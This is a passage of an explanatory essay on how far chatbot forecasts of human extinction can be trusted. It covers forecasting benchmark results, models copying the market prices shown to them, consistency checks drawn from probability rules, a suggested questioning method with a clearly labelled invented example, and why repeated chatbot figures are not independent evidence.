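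A competition on Metaculus avoids this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been 20 points. In two separate tests, then, the best AI forecasters did about as well as the best people. A larger team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, finishing 12 points behind the professionals.

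The best forecasting systems are more specialised than ordinary chatbots. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news, and combines forecasts from several models. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

#### The price in the prompt

On market questions, ForecastBench shows each forecaster the market's own probability, so a forecaster can do well simply by copying it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions.

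In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the displayed market price every time. In August 2026 that score would have been 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. None did clearly better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close.

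The benchmark also runs its own standard models with and without the price. They scored about 68 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% to every question. Those scores are medians over 30 runs, so the newest models may do better without the price. Even so, much of these models' apparent forecasting ability came from using somebody else's forecast.

A chatbot asked for the probability of extinction can stay close to published estimates, just as it can stay close to the market price when asked about next month's election. The published estimates are a much worse guide, because the market price reflects the judgment of traders who lose money when they are wrong, while nobody has lost anything by being wrong about extinction.

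### Why skill over months does not extend to 2050

ForecastBench has questions with horizons of up to ten years, but Good Judgment notes that those resolved so far mostly have the shortest horizons. The human forecasts date from 2024, so no comparison with superforecasters can yet cover more than about two and a half years, roughly a tenth of the horizon of a forecast for 2050.

Much of the information that helps AI systems answer short-range questions is missing for long-range questions such as extinction. To forecast a share price, a system can look up how often it has risen in a month, read yesterday's news, and start from the market price. There is no record of how often civilisations have lost control of superintelligent machines. Forecasts of 1% and one in a million also get almost the same Brier score, so a system could rank first on ForecastBench and still be wrong about extinction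 by a factor of thousands.

Even the best forecasters have been weak at predicting AI progress, and any forecast of extinction from AI depends on it. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it went on to solve two.

AI systems are also weak at conditional forecasts, on which most estimates for 2050 rely. According to Alexander, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions in about late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and were working on a new test.

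### Checking whether the answers fit together

Anyone can check whether a chatbot's forecasts contradict each other, even though nobody can score its forecast of extinction. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) derives tests for AI systems from the rules of probability, and four of these tests apply directly to extinction.

| Test | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 3% for extinction by 2100 requires 97% for survival |
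| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same event must get the same probability | "2%" and "1 in 50" |
| Consequence | If one event guarantees another, it can't be more probable | Extinction by 2050 can't be likelier than extinction by 2100 |
| And/or | Two events' probabilities must add up to the probability of either plus the probability of both | If AI causes a catastrophe with probability 4% and warming with 1%, "either" could be 4.5% and "both" 0.5% |

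Models have probably become better at this since 2024. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that forecasting agents now account for the fact that probabilities must add up to 100%, though he works with a company that builds them. The arithmetic in Opper's first-principles poll shows that lapses still happen.

A chatbot's answers may seem to contradict each other because the questions differ. In one Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 both chose a 26% to 50% risk of catastrophe from AI. In another, which asked about human extinction from all causes over the next century, both chose 25%. These answers can both be right, even though the figure for AI alone is higher, because many catastrophes leave survivors.

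Passing these tests shows only that the chatbot's answers are coherent. A chatbot could state ten times the true probability for every risk below 1% and still rank the time horizons and causes correctly.

### How to question a chatbot about extinction

The questions about AI and climate change have to specify the same outcome and time period. For AI, a usable question is, "What is the probability that AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by the end of 2100?" The climate question should change only the cause. Both should count extinction by an indirect route, such as a war, if it would not have happened without AI or, in the climate question, without the warming.

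Each question needs a fresh chat, with any memory of earlier conversations turned off. In a single chat, the model generates each answer from text that includes its earlier ones, so it can keep its figures consistent with them. The user should not mention their own opinion. Asking each question five times is enough to show how much the figure varies by chance, and the median is a reasonable summary. It helps to ask for "1 in X" as well as a percentage, since changing the format had an enormous effect on the public's answers.

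The same set of questions should cover extinction by 2050 as well as by 2100, and from any cause as well as from AI and from climate change. The user can then ask for the source of each figure and open it to check which outcome and date the figure refers to and who gave it. Repeating these steps with a chatbot from a different developer may reveal a bias in one company's training, but not a bias that both companies share.

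Suppose someone did this with two chatbots. All the numbers here are invented.

| Extinction | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2050 | 3% | 1% |
| From AI by 2100 | 2% | 5% |
| From AI by 2100, asked as "1 in X" | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 25 |
| From climate change by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| From any cause by 2100 | 1.5% | 6% |

None of Chatbot A's percentages is worth quoting, because they contradict each other. It gives extinction from AI a higher probability by 2050 than by 2100, and a higher probability than extinction from all causes combined. Its figure for 2100 also falls by a factor of 40, from 2% to 0.05%, when the format changes.

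Chatbot B passes because its figures rise with the time horizon, its total exceeds each part, and its 1 in 25 is close to its 5%. Asked for sources, it cites the AI Impacts survey for the 5% and Ord's book for the 0.1%. In both sources, the figure includes outcomes that people survive, so neither is a probability of extinction. Chatbot B's answers imply that AI is 50 times as likely as climate change to cause extinction, but that ratio compares the median estimate from a group of AI researchers with one philosopher's judgment. Ord's own estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for climate change, and a reader who wants a comparison from a single source would do better to cite those figures.

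### Why a repeated 5% is not a second opinion

Chatbot B's answer of 5% gives no further evidence about the risk to a user who has already read about the AI Impacts survey, though the matching figure may reassure or alarm them. The chatbot would have repeated the survey's figure whether or not the survey was right.

Counting a chatbot's repetition of a survey result as further evidence can badly distort a judgment. Suppose a reader thinks the risk from AI is equally likely to be high or low, and believes the survey's result was twice as likely if the risk is high as if it is low. The survey should raise the reader's probability that the risk is high from 50% to 67%. If the reader then counted the chatbot as an independent survey with the same result, the odds would double again and the probability would rise to 80%. Counting ten chatbots that had all learned from the same survey would raise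 it to 99.95%, although the reader would have learned nothing beyond the survey's result.

A chatbot can still be useful to this reader. It might find a study they had missed or point out a flaw in the survey's wording, and they could check either one themselves. If they then changed their mind, their reason would be the study or the flaw, which they could cite without mentioning the chatbot.

The same reasoning applies to Kauk's 241 models. If most of them learned their figure from the same few surveys and articles, their agreement shows how widely those sources have spread. Developers will probably train the next models on articles about his result, and those models may then agree even more closely on 10%.
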